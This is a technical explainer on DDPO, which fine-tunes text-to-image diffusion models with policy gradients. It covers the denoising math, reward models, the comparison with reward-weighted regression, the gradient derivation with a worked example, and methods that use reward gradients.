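# DDPO: Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Policy Gradients

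## Diffusion models, rewards and policies

Denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) fine-tunes text-to-image models so that their images score higher on a measure the user has chosen. Black, Janner and colleagues introduced it in May 2023 in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and shifts towards behaviour that scored well.

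One of the paper's test cases, image file size, shows why DDPO is useful. A user can prompt Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, for a cat, but not for a cat whose image file is small. Text-to-image models learn from captioned images, and captions rarely mention file size, so the training data contain almost nothing that connects the words to the property. But file size is easy to measure once an image exists. DDPO generates images, measures their file sizes, and changes the model so that it produces small files more often.

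### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to undo damage. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the version of the recipe on which DDPO builds. It begins with a fixed procedure, the forward process, which takes a training image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise $T$ times over:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

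Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ means an independent standard normal number for every value in the image, and $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds. Because a sum of Gaussians is again Gaussian, there is a shortcut from the clean image to any noise level:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s).$$

Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ steps, with $\beta_t$ rising linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With this schedule, the original image has about 28% of its strength in $x_{500}$ and about 0.6% in $x_{1000}$, which is practically all noise.

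Training draws an image, a step number $t$ and some noise $\epsilon$, and combines them with the shortcut formula. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, then predicts the noise from the mixture $x_t$. The loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$, where $c$ is the prompt, which text-to-image models take as an extra input (the 2020 models had none).

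Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and makes one denoising step after another, numbered $T$ down to 1, each from a noisier image $x_t$ to a slightly cleaner $x_{t-1}$. Every step is a draw from a Gaussian:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big).$$

The mean comes from the network's noise prediction, written $\hat\epsilon$ for short:

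$$\mu_\theta = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}, \qquad k_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The sampler therefore subtracts a portion $k_t$ of the predicted noise and rescales. It then adds fresh noise of standard deviation $\sigma_t$, which depends on the step number and which training leaves alone. The whole chain $x_T, \dots, x_0$ is a trajectory. Ho and colleagues observed that the large features of an image settle first along it and the details last.

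Each denoising step is Gaussian, so a standard formula gives its probability density from $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$. The probability of the finished image is harder to compute because it requires integrating over every trajectory that could have ended there.

Ho and colleagues chose plain squared error as their loss over a more principled option, a bound on the log-likelihood (how probable the model makes the training data). On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, training on the bound gave a marginally better likelihood than squared error (3.70 against 3.75 bits per dimension, lower being better) but much worse images. Its FID score, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, was 13.51 against 3.17. So in 2020 likelihood was already a poor stand-in for what people wanted from an image generator, and researchers were already choosing losses by how the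 images looked. DDPO trains directly on the measure of interest.

### Latents and guidance

Two additions separate the 2020 recipe from Stable Diffusion, and both affect how one reads the DDPO experiments.

The first reduces the large amount of computation needed to run a big network hundreds of times over every pixel. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train, and that much of this computation went into detail people can't see. They therefore trained an autoencoder beforehand. Its encoder compresses an image into a smaller array, the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. With a downsampling factor of 8, for example, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. Noising and denoising happen on latents, and the decoder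 runs once, at the end. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoising network let each part of the latent use those vectors.

Stable Diffusion is a model of this kind, so its $x_0$ is, strictly speaking, a latent, and a measure such as file size applies to the decoded image. In the DDPO literature, however, $x_0$ usually denotes the finished image.

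The other addition is classifier-free guidance, which makes images follow the prompt more closely. Earlier practice was to steer the sampler with the gradients of a separate image classifier, which somebody had to train specially on noisy images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got rid of the classifier. During training they blank out the condition (here, the prompt) at random some of the time, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At sampling time the two predictions are mixed. In the notation of Black and colleagues,

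$$\tilde\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) = w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t).$$

At $w = 1$ this is the ordinary prediction given the prompt. Black and colleagues use $w = 5$, which moves the prediction five times as far from the one made without the prompt, in the same direction. The guided prediction then goes into the formula for the mean, so each denoising step is still a Gaussian with the same variance but a different mean. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

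Guidance doesn't solve the file-size problem, though. It amplifies the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, so if the words "small file" make no useful difference, multiplying that difference by five won't help.

### Rewards

A reward function $r(x_0, c)$ is any procedure that takes a finished image $x_0$ and its prompt $c$ and returns one number, with higher numbers for better images. *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Black, 2023), a shorter article for general readers, defines the compressibility reward as the negative of the image's JPEG file size in kilobytes. All images have the same resolution, so only their content can change the file size. This reward ignores the prompt and can be computed in a few lines of code.

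Most rewards of practical interest are themselves neural networks, because no one can write a formula for a good picture. The usual way to build such a reward model, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, describe it, is to show people two images for the same prompt, record which they prefer, and fit a network that gives the preferred image the higher score. Four names recur in work on DDPO:

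- The LAION aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people would find an image. It is a linear model on top of CLIP, a network that represents images and texts as comparable vectors, and it learned from 176,000 human ratings on a scale of 1 to 10. It takes no account of the prompt.
- ImageReward learned from human judgements of images together with their prompts, so it also covers whether the picture matches the request.
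- PickScore is a version of CLIP that its developers tuned on users' choices between pairs of generated images.
- HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, is another CLIP-based model of human choices, with its own collection of comparisons.

All four rewards are proxies for human judgement, and a model can raise its score without producing images people like better.

With a reward in hand, the goal of training fits on one line:

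$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c),\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}\big[\,r(x_0, c)\,\big].$$

The model generates an image for a prompt $c$ drawn from a list, the image is scored, and the scores are averaged over many repetitions. Training should change $\theta$ to raise this average. The experimenter chooses the list of prompts, $p(c)$. For compressibility, Black and colleagues used the names of all 398 animals in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs.

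Suppose the reward is the negative of file size in kB, and that for the prompt "a cat" a model produces plain images of 40 kB a quarter of the time and detailed images of 120 kB otherwise. The expected reward is −100. If training raises the share of plain images to three quarters, the expected reward rises to −60, although neither kind of image has become smaller. If the model produces only plain images, the expected reward is −40, the highest possible in this example. $J(\theta)$ doesn't penalize this loss of variety. It also doesn't include the original training data, so it has no term that keeps the images realistic. Experimenters who want to preserve these qualities have to include them in the reward or add some other restraint.

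### Decisions, policies and the distance between two models

In reinforcement learning, the standard way to describe a problem in which several choices lead to a score is a Markov decision process. An example is a cook seasoning a soup in ten rounds. The state is the soup's current taste and the number of rounds left. The action is what the cook adds, such as salt, lemon, chilli or nothing. A transition rule gives the next state, which can be partly random because some chillies are hotter than others. The reward is zero until the soup is served, when the guests judge it. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If two soups taste the same and have the same number of rounds left, it doesn't matter how each came to taste that way.

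A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each action $a$ in each state $s$, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule and a reward function, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. DDPO treats the sampler as the agent. Each denoising step is an action, and the reward comes when the image is finished. DDPO improves the policy with a policy gradient, which is an estimate, from sampled behaviour and its rewards, of how the policy's parameters should change to raise the expected reward.

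One more quantity comes up repeatedly, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average, over samples from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each sample is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the cat example, if the share of plain images rises from a quarter to three quarters, the new model has a KL divergence of 0.55 from the old one. If the new model produces only plain images, the divergence is 1.39. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence of the old model from the plain-only model is infinite, because the old model produces detailed images that the plain-only model never does.

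For two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2 I$, the KL divergence reduces to $\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$, the squared distance between their means relative to the noise variance. This makes the divergence between two versions of a diffusion model easy to compute at any single denoising step. Researchers who want to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original often use it as a penalty.

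### Where the method came from

Researchers treated image generation as a series of decisions before DDPO. Black and colleagues credit Philip Bachman and Doina Precup, who framed data generation this way in 2015 and applied reinforcement learning to images, years before diffusion models produced good images.

In *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, published in January 2023, Fan and Lee used policy gradients to train diffusion models, by their own account the first to do so. They wanted to make sampling faster. A diffusion sampler limited to a few steps usually loses quality if it imitates the full-length process, so they let theirs take a different path from noise to image. They trained it with a critic, a network that learns to score real and generated images as differently as possible, much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, an older type of image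 generator. The sampler was trained to reduce the gap between the scores of real and generated images. Fan and Lee proved that gradient descent on this gap is equivalent to a policy gradient with the critic's score of the final image as the reward. With 10 steps, their fine-tuned samplers matched or beat the image quality of the 1,000-step model. But the goal was still to reproduce the training distribution, and the critic had to keep learning as the sampler changed.

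In February 2023 Kimin Lee and colleagues used a simpler method to fine-tune a diffusion model on human preferences. They generated images from the pretrained model, weighted each by its reward, and continued ordinary diffusion training on the weighted set. Black and colleagues treat this as a single round of reward-weighted regression, and they used a version with repeated rounds as the main baseline for DDPO. They object that the diffusion loss only approximates a likelihood, so weighting it by reward optimizes $J(\theta)$ "only very approximately".

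In May 2023, two concurrent papers, DDPO and DPOK, combined the policy gradient with rewards that people care about. DPOK came from a group that included Fan and Lee of the January paper, as well as Kimin Lee. It used ImageReward as its only reward, added a KL penalty, and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. DDPO used no KL penalty, trained on up to 398 prompts at once, and tried several quite different rewards.

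DDPO is therefore less original than its reputation might suggest. Black and colleagues say that their derivation follows Fan and Lee's. They changed the reward from a critic that measures distance to the training data to any function that returns a number for an image. They then showed on Stable Diffusion that the same gradient could optimise qualities as different as file size and aesthetic quality.

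## Turning image generation into a sequence of decisions

A policy gradient makes well-rewarded outcomes more probable, so it has to work with their probabilities. A language model supplies these directly: it writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability, and the product is the probability of the text. A diffusion model supplies no such number for an image. Infinitely many trajectories can end in the same image, and the image's probability is the total over all of them:

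$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T \mid c)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T.$$

The expression under the integral is easy to evaluate because it is a product of Gaussian densities, but the integral itself is impractical to compute. Black and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion with 50 denoising steps, and each latent has 16,384 numbers (a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at every point), so the integral runs over about 819,000 variables. Sampling many trajectories and counting how many end near the image in question doesn't help either, because practically none would.

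Black and colleagues compared two ways around this. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) treats the finished image as a single action and approximates its probability. DDPO treats each denoising step as an action, whose probability can be computed exactly.

### The finished image as one action

RWR changes ordinary diffusion training very little. The current model generates images, the reward function scores them, and training continues on those images with the usual denoising loss, except that each image's loss carries a weight that depends on its reward. Then the updated model generates a new set. The standard weight is exponential:

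$$w_{\mathrm{RWR}}(x_0, c) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\beta\, r(x_0, c)\big).$$

$Z$ makes the weights sum to one, and $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how steeply they rise with reward. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the noise levels $\beta_t$.) For two images with rewards 7 and 5, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40 at $\beta = 0.2$, the value Black and colleagues used. At $\beta = 2$ they would be 0.98 and 0.02, so the worse image would have almost no effect on training.

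The other weight is a threshold:

$$w_{\mathrm{sparse}}(x_0, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x_0, c) \ge C,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This amounts to generating many images, discarding the bad ones and fine-tuning on the rest. Black and colleagues set $C$ so that 90% of the images fell below it. In both versions, each round used 10,000 images and 400 parameter updates.

Before DDPO, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a single round of weighted training in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, with the reward itself as the weight. They trained the reward model on people's ratings of about 27,000 Stable Diffusion images as good or bad matches to their prompts. They also kept training on 625,000 images from Stable Diffusion's original training data, which made the results look more natural. They report up to 47% better alignment between image and prompt, with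 slightly worse image quality. They thought reinforcement learning with fresh samples might produce better models, but put it off because it usually takes a lot of tuning.

The exponential weight makes sense if the aim is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty of $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the old model. The best distribution is then the old one multiplied by $\exp(\beta r)$ and rescaled. If the old model generates the samples, maximising their weighted log-likelihood fits the new model to that distribution.

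But the argument needs $\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, and the denoising loss doesn't contain it. The loss comes from a lower bound, which the survey *Diffusion Models in Vision* (2022) derives with Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms):

$$\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0, \dots, x_T \mid c)}{q(x_1, \dots, x_T \mid x_0)}\right].$$

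Here $q$ is the forward process, and the right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The ELBO is easy to estimate because sampling from $q$ only requires adding noise to an image. The gap between the two sides is a KL divergence that measures how much the denoising trajectories differ from the noising ones, and it changes during training.

Suppose an image has a log-likelihood of −10 and a lower bound of −12, and training raises the bound to −11. This guarantees only that the log-likelihood is at least −11. The image may have become more probable, or its log-likelihood may have fallen to −10.9 while the gap narrowed. In practice, people also train with a squared error that weights the noise levels differently from the true bound. For these reasons, Black and colleagues regard RWR on diffusion models as lacking a theoretical justification.

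The bound causes more trouble when the aim is to make an image less probable, because lowering a lower bound on the likelihood doesn't necessarily lower the likelihood itself. In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) needed strictly positive weights to prove that the weighted denoising loss bounds the weighted log-likelihood. RWR's weights are never negative, so at most it can ignore a bad image. *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the same weakness, the inability to correct samples that did worse than average, as one reason to avoid the ELBO in models that generate text by diffusion.

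### Each denoising step as an action

DDPO leaves the sampler as it is and describes it differently. In the table, both methods appear as Markov decision processes.

| | RWR | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| State | the prompt $c$ | $(c, t, x_t)$ |
| Action | the image $x_0$ | the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, which nobody can evaluate | $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)$, a Gaussian |
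| Start | a prompt from $p(c)$ | a prompt from $p(c)$, step number $T$, pure noise $x_T$ |
| Transition | the process ends | to $(c, t-1, x_{t-1})$, with certainty |
| Reward | $r(x_0, c)$ | $r(x_0, c)$ for the action that produces $x_0$, zero before |

The state has to include the prompt and the step number as well as the noisy image, because the network takes all three as inputs and the amount of fresh noise depends on the step number.

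The action is the whole of $x_{t-1}$, all 16,384 numbers at once. Choosing it determines the next state, so the transition involves no chance. All the randomness after the starting noise comes from the policy, whereas in the soup example some came from the environment, because the chillies varied unpredictably in strength.

The main gain is a simpler policy. The distribution of finished images for "a cat" is very complicated, with separate regions for tabbies on sofas and line drawings of kittens, but the distribution for a single step is one Gaussian, whose density is a one-line formula. The complexity of the image distribution comes from chaining the steps.

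The reward is zero until the last action, so the total reward of a trajectory is $r(x_0, c)$. Maximising the expected total reward is therefore exactly equivalent to maximising $J(\theta)$.

### The gradient, line by line

The derivation that follows is Fan and Lee's, with a general reward in place of their critic. Start from the goal and replace the image's probability with the integral over trajectories:

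$$\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\; r(x_0, c)\; dx_{0:T}\right],$$

where $x_{0:T}$ stands for the whole trajectory. The gradient then moves inside the integral:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\int \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\; r(x_0, c)\; dx_{0:T}\right].$$

The parameters affect which images appear but not the score of a given image, so the gradient acts only on the probability and no derivative of $r$ is needed. Moving the gradient inside the integral requires continuity assumptions. Fan and Lee assumed that the integrand and its gradient are continuous in both the parameters and the images. Fan and colleagues state the same result with continuity in the parameters only. This suits a reward like JPEG file size, which jumps as pixels change.

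The integral is still intractable, and it isn't yet an average over anything one could sample. The log-derivative identity fixes this. By the chain rule, $\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta p / p$, and so $\nabla_\theta p = p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$. Substituting gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_{0:T} \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x_0, c)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\,\big].$$

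Now the right-hand side is an average over trajectories that the sampler itself produces. To estimate it, one generates some images and averages.

Each step depends only on the state before it, so the probability of a trajectory factorises:

$$p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c).$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise $p(x_T)$ contains no parameters and drops out, which leaves

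$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right].$$

Black and colleagues call this version DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$, for "score function". Their second version reuses trajectories for several updates and applies importance ratios to correct for the change in the model.

In the original paper, the sum in this formula starts at $t = 0$. Taken literally, that adds a step from $x_0$ to an $x_{-1}$ after the image is finished. The error is only in the notation, and later work repeats it, including *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Fan and colleagues correctly run the sum from 1 to $T$, which gives 50 terms for a 50-step sampler.

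What remains is the gradient for one step. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$ and variance $\sigma_t^2 I$,

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

The sampled $x_{t-1}$ counts as fixed data here, and only $\mu_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \left(\frac{\partial \mu_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

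The numerator is the noise that the sampler added to the network's output $\mu_\theta$ at that step. The update moves $\mu_\theta$ towards the resulting image in proportion to the reward, or away from it if the reward is negative. DDPO thus makes the random steps that preceded good images a little more likely.

DDPO and RWR therefore train the network toward different targets. DDPO uses the noisy step that the sampler actually took, while RWR adds new noise to the finished image and uses the direction back to that image, regardless of how the sampler reached it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) draws the same contrast between trajectory-based training and training on finished images.

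Replacing the image with its trajectory introduces no bias. The trajectory gradient, averaged over all trajectories that end in a particular image, is exactly the gradient of $\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$, which is intractable to compute. A single trajectory gives a noisy estimate of this gradient.

### Two meanings of "score"

The estimator is much older than diffusion models. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces it to work by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva in 1968 and Rubinstein in 1969. It was attractive because it estimates the entire gradient from one simulation of a system, whereas the obvious alternative is to change each parameter slightly in turn and run a new simulation each time. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) lists its names, including likelihood-ratio method, REINFORCE and score-function estimator.

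The last of these names can be confusing, because people also say that diffusion models learn a "score". In statistics, and in DDPO$_{\mathrm{SF}}$, the score is $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$, a gradient with respect to the parameters. It has one entry for every weight in the network and shows how to change the model to make a given sample more probable. In the diffusion literature, the score is $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, a gradient with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry for every number in the image and shows how to change a noisy image to make it more probable under a given model. Up to a negative factor, it is the network's noise prediction. A diffusion model therefore computes the image score at every sampling step, while the parameter score is used only in training.

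Trajectory probabilities must add up to one, so making some trajectories more probable makes others less probable. The parameter score therefore averages zero over the model's own samples, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the true gradient.

### Why the sampler must be random

The step gradient has $\sigma_t^2$ in the denominator, so the noise can't be zero. With $\sigma_t = 0$, the sampler always lands exactly on $\mu_\theta$, so the numerator is also zero and the gradient is undefined. Even the slightest change in the parameters would move the mean and give the sampled step a probability density of zero. A given starting noise would also always lead to the same image, so training could never compare a step with the alternatives.

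This restriction matters in practice because, as Sheng and colleagues point out, people usually prefer deterministic samplers when they use a model, for consistency and speed, even if they fine-tuned it with a random one. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) showed that $\sigma_t$ can be chosen largely freely at sampling time. The same trained network works with the original noise level, with less, or with none, and the version with none is called DDIM. DDPO can train any diffusion model whose sampler adds noise. For newer generators with deterministic paths, *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) lists workarounds, including adding noise to the sampler and estimating the likelihood by other means.

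Unlike DDPO, an ELBO-based method doesn't need random sampling or the intermediate latents. It works from finished images alone, so it can use any sampler, including a fast deterministic one. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the policy-gradient formula, the likelihood estimate and the sampler on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They found that the likelihood estimate mattered most and that the ELBO worked best. Their best method raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, from 0.24 to 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours. By their count, it was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, a successor of DDPO that uses step probabilities.

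So Black and colleagues were right that the bound is only an approximation, but exact step probabilities don't necessarily train a model faster. The result also doesn't vindicate RWR in the form they tested. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) classes the newer ELBO methods as an online kind of reward-weighted regression, but Choi and colleagues subtract the average reward within each group of images, so training pushes the model away from below-average images. They also correct for the difference between the current model and the one that generated the images. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, this correction can make the updates sensitive to estimation noise, because methods of this type exponentiate the difference between two ELBO estimates.

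### A worked example in one dimension

Shrink the image to a single number and the network to a single parameter. The mean of each step is $\mu = \theta x_t$, with $\theta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, and the sampler takes two steps from a starting value of 1.0. The derivative of $\theta x_t$ with respect to $\theta$ is $x_t$, so the gradient for a step is

$$\frac{x_{t-1} - \theta x_t}{\sigma^2}\; x_t.$$

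Suppose the sampler produces two trajectories, one from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.3 and the other from 1.0 to 0.3 to 0.25.

| Step | Mean | Deviation from the mean | Step gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.50 | +0.30 | (0.30 / 0.25) × 1.0 = 1.20 |
| 0.8 → 0.3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | (−0.10 / 0.25) × 0.8 = −0.32 |
| 1.0 → 0.3 | 0.50 | −0.20 | (−0.20 / 0.25) × 1.0 = −0.80 |
| 0.3 → 0.25 | 0.15 | +0.10 | (0.10 / 0.25) × 0.3 = 0.12 |

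The step gradients add up to 0.88 for the trajectory that ends at 0.3 and to −0.68 for the one that ends at 0.25. A larger $\theta$ would make the former more probable and the latter less. Now let the image 0.3 receive a reward of 7 and the image 0.25 a reward of 5. The estimated policy gradient is the average of reward times sum:

$$\frac{7 \times 0.88 + 5 \times (-0.68)}{2} = \frac{6.16 - 3.40}{2} = 1.38.$$

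With a learning rate of 0.01, $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.5138. This raises the probability density of the trajectory with reward 7 by about 1.2% and lowers that of the trajectory with reward 5 by about 1.0%.

The worse trajectory became less likely even though its reward was positive. Each trajectory's gradient moved $\theta$ in the direction that made that trajectory more likely, and the one with the larger reward outweighed the other. The reward of 7 also multiplied the gradients of both steps in its trajectory, including the second, which on its own would have lowered $\theta$. DDPO has no information about which step contributed to the reward.

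This problem is small enough to check the estimate against the exact answer. Suppose the rewards follow the rule $r = 40x_0 - 5$, which gives 7 for 0.3 and 5 for 0.25. Starting from 1.0, the average end point is $\theta^2$, so the expected reward is $40\theta^2 - 5$ and its derivative at $\theta = 0.5$ is exactly 40. The estimate of 1.38 has the right sign but is far too small. The two trajectories happened to end only 0.05 apart, while end points have a standard deviation of 0.56, so the pair contained very little information about what raises the reward.

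The estimator's expected value is 40, but estimates from single trajectories have a standard deviation of about 82. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient takes roughly 420 trajectories, even with only one parameter and two steps.

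## Reward values or reward gradients

In the earlier example of a two-step sampler with one parameter, DDPO needed about 420 trajectories to estimate a single derivative accurately, although the reward followed a simple rule, $r = 40x_0 - 5$. The slope of this rule is 40, so any increase in $x_0$ raises the reward by 40 times as much. DDPO used the reward values 7 and 5 but not the slope.

A method that uses the reward's slope gives a much more accurate estimate from the same two trajectories. It holds each step's random noise fixed and calculates how the end point would move if $\theta$ rose slightly. In the trajectory 1.0 → 0.8 → 0.3, the first step multiplies $\theta$ by 1.0, so its result moves at a rate of 1.0. The second step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.8 and also passes on half of the first step's movement (because $\theta = 0.5$), so the end point moves at a rate of 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.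 Multiplying by the slope of 40 gives 52. The trajectory 1.0 → 0.3 → 0.25 gives (0.3 + 0.5) × 40 = 32. The average is 42, close to the exact answer of 40, whereas DDPO's estimator gave 1.38. Single-trajectory estimates have a standard deviation of 20, compared with about 82 for DDPO, so 25 trajectories give the same precision as 420 with DDPO.

Whether a task needs DDPO therefore depends mostly on whether its reward has a useful gradient and on how much compute and memory it takes to backpropagate that gradient through the sampler.

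### The derivatives each method needs

Both methods maximise the same expected reward $J(\theta)$. The reward-gradient method treats the whole sampler as one function $G_\theta$, which turns a prompt and a set of random draws $\epsilon$ into an image. The draws don't depend on the parameters, so the gradient can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,\epsilon}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r(G_\theta(\epsilon, c), c)\big].$$

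The chain rule splits this into one contribution per denoising step, as in DDPO. With $\mu_t$ short for $\mu_\theta(x_t, c, t)$, the contributions of step $t$ are

$$\text{DDPO:}\quad r(x_0, c)\;\frac{(x_{t-1} - \mu_t)^\top}{\sigma_t^2}\;\frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial \theta}$$

$$\text{reward gradient:}\quad \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c)^\top\; A_1 A_2 \cdots A_{t-1}\;\frac{\partial \mu_t}{\partial \theta}.$$

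Each $A_s = \partial \mu_s / \partial x_s$ is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how the output of step $s$ changes with its input image. Both expressions end with the same factor, which describes how the parameters move the output of step $t$. They differ in the vector that sets the direction in which the output moves. DDPO builds this vector by multiplying the random noise the sampler added by the reward. The other method starts from the gradient of the reward and carries it back through all the later steps.

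| Derivative | DDPO | Full reward gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Denoiser's output with respect to its parameters | at every step | at every step |
| Denoiser's output with respect to its input image | no | at every step except step $T$ |
| Decoded image with respect to the latent | no | yes |
| Reward with respect to the image | no | yes |

DDPO doesn't use the gradient of the reward, but it still runs backpropagation through the denoiser, the standard procedure for computing a network's derivatives from its output backwards. The common label "gradient-free" is therefore true only of the reward. Ding and Jin's practical handbook, *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024), marks three places where a DDPO program has to cut the flow of derivatives: the image that enters each step, the image that leaves it, and the reward. Without the cut at the outgoing image, which is easy to overlook, the software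 differentiates through $x_{t-1}$ as $\mu_t$ plus noise. The difference $x_{t-1} - \mu_t$ then doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient is exactly zero.

(The handbook also prints the gradient of the log-probability with its sign reversed.)

For a smooth reward the two methods agree on average. This follows from Stein's identity, which holds for any smooth function $f$ of a Gaussian variable:

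$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(\mu + \sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

The left side multiplies the function's values by the noise, as DDPO does, and the right side averages the function's gradients. So for a smooth reward, the choice between the two depends on noise in the gradient estimates, memory use and training stability.

### Rewards without a usable gradient

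Some rewards, such as those based on JPEG file size, aren't smooth. JPEG compression rounds values to whole numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the file size the same and occasionally makes it jump. The derivative of the file size is therefore zero almost everywhere, and following it would leave the model unchanged.

Yet the *expected* file size changes smoothly with the parameters, because the sampler's noise spreads its images across many jumps. Suppose a one-number image $x$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1, and the reward is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. At $\mu = 0$, raising the mean increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.40. The reward's gradient is zero for every sample, so its average is zero however many samples are used. DDPO's estimator multiplies the reward by the noise, $x - \mu$, and averages to the correct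 rate of 0.40.

A language model's judgement of an image is also hard to differentiate. If the model runs on a company's server and returns only text, the user can't compute a gradient through it. Even on the user's own computer, a choice between "yes" and "no" is discontinuous. A person's rating has no accessible derivative at all. DDPO's original rewards included both file size and a vision-language model's judgement, which made the case for using only reward values look stronger than it is for the field as a whole.

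Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, argued that many rewards are differentiable, or have a differentiable approximation, and that reinforcement learning discards useful information in those cases. They are right about the rewards most people use. The LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are all neural networks, and anyone with the weights can compute their gradients. The same is true of object detectors, and Clark and colleagues used one to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market and add strawberries to bowls of fruit.

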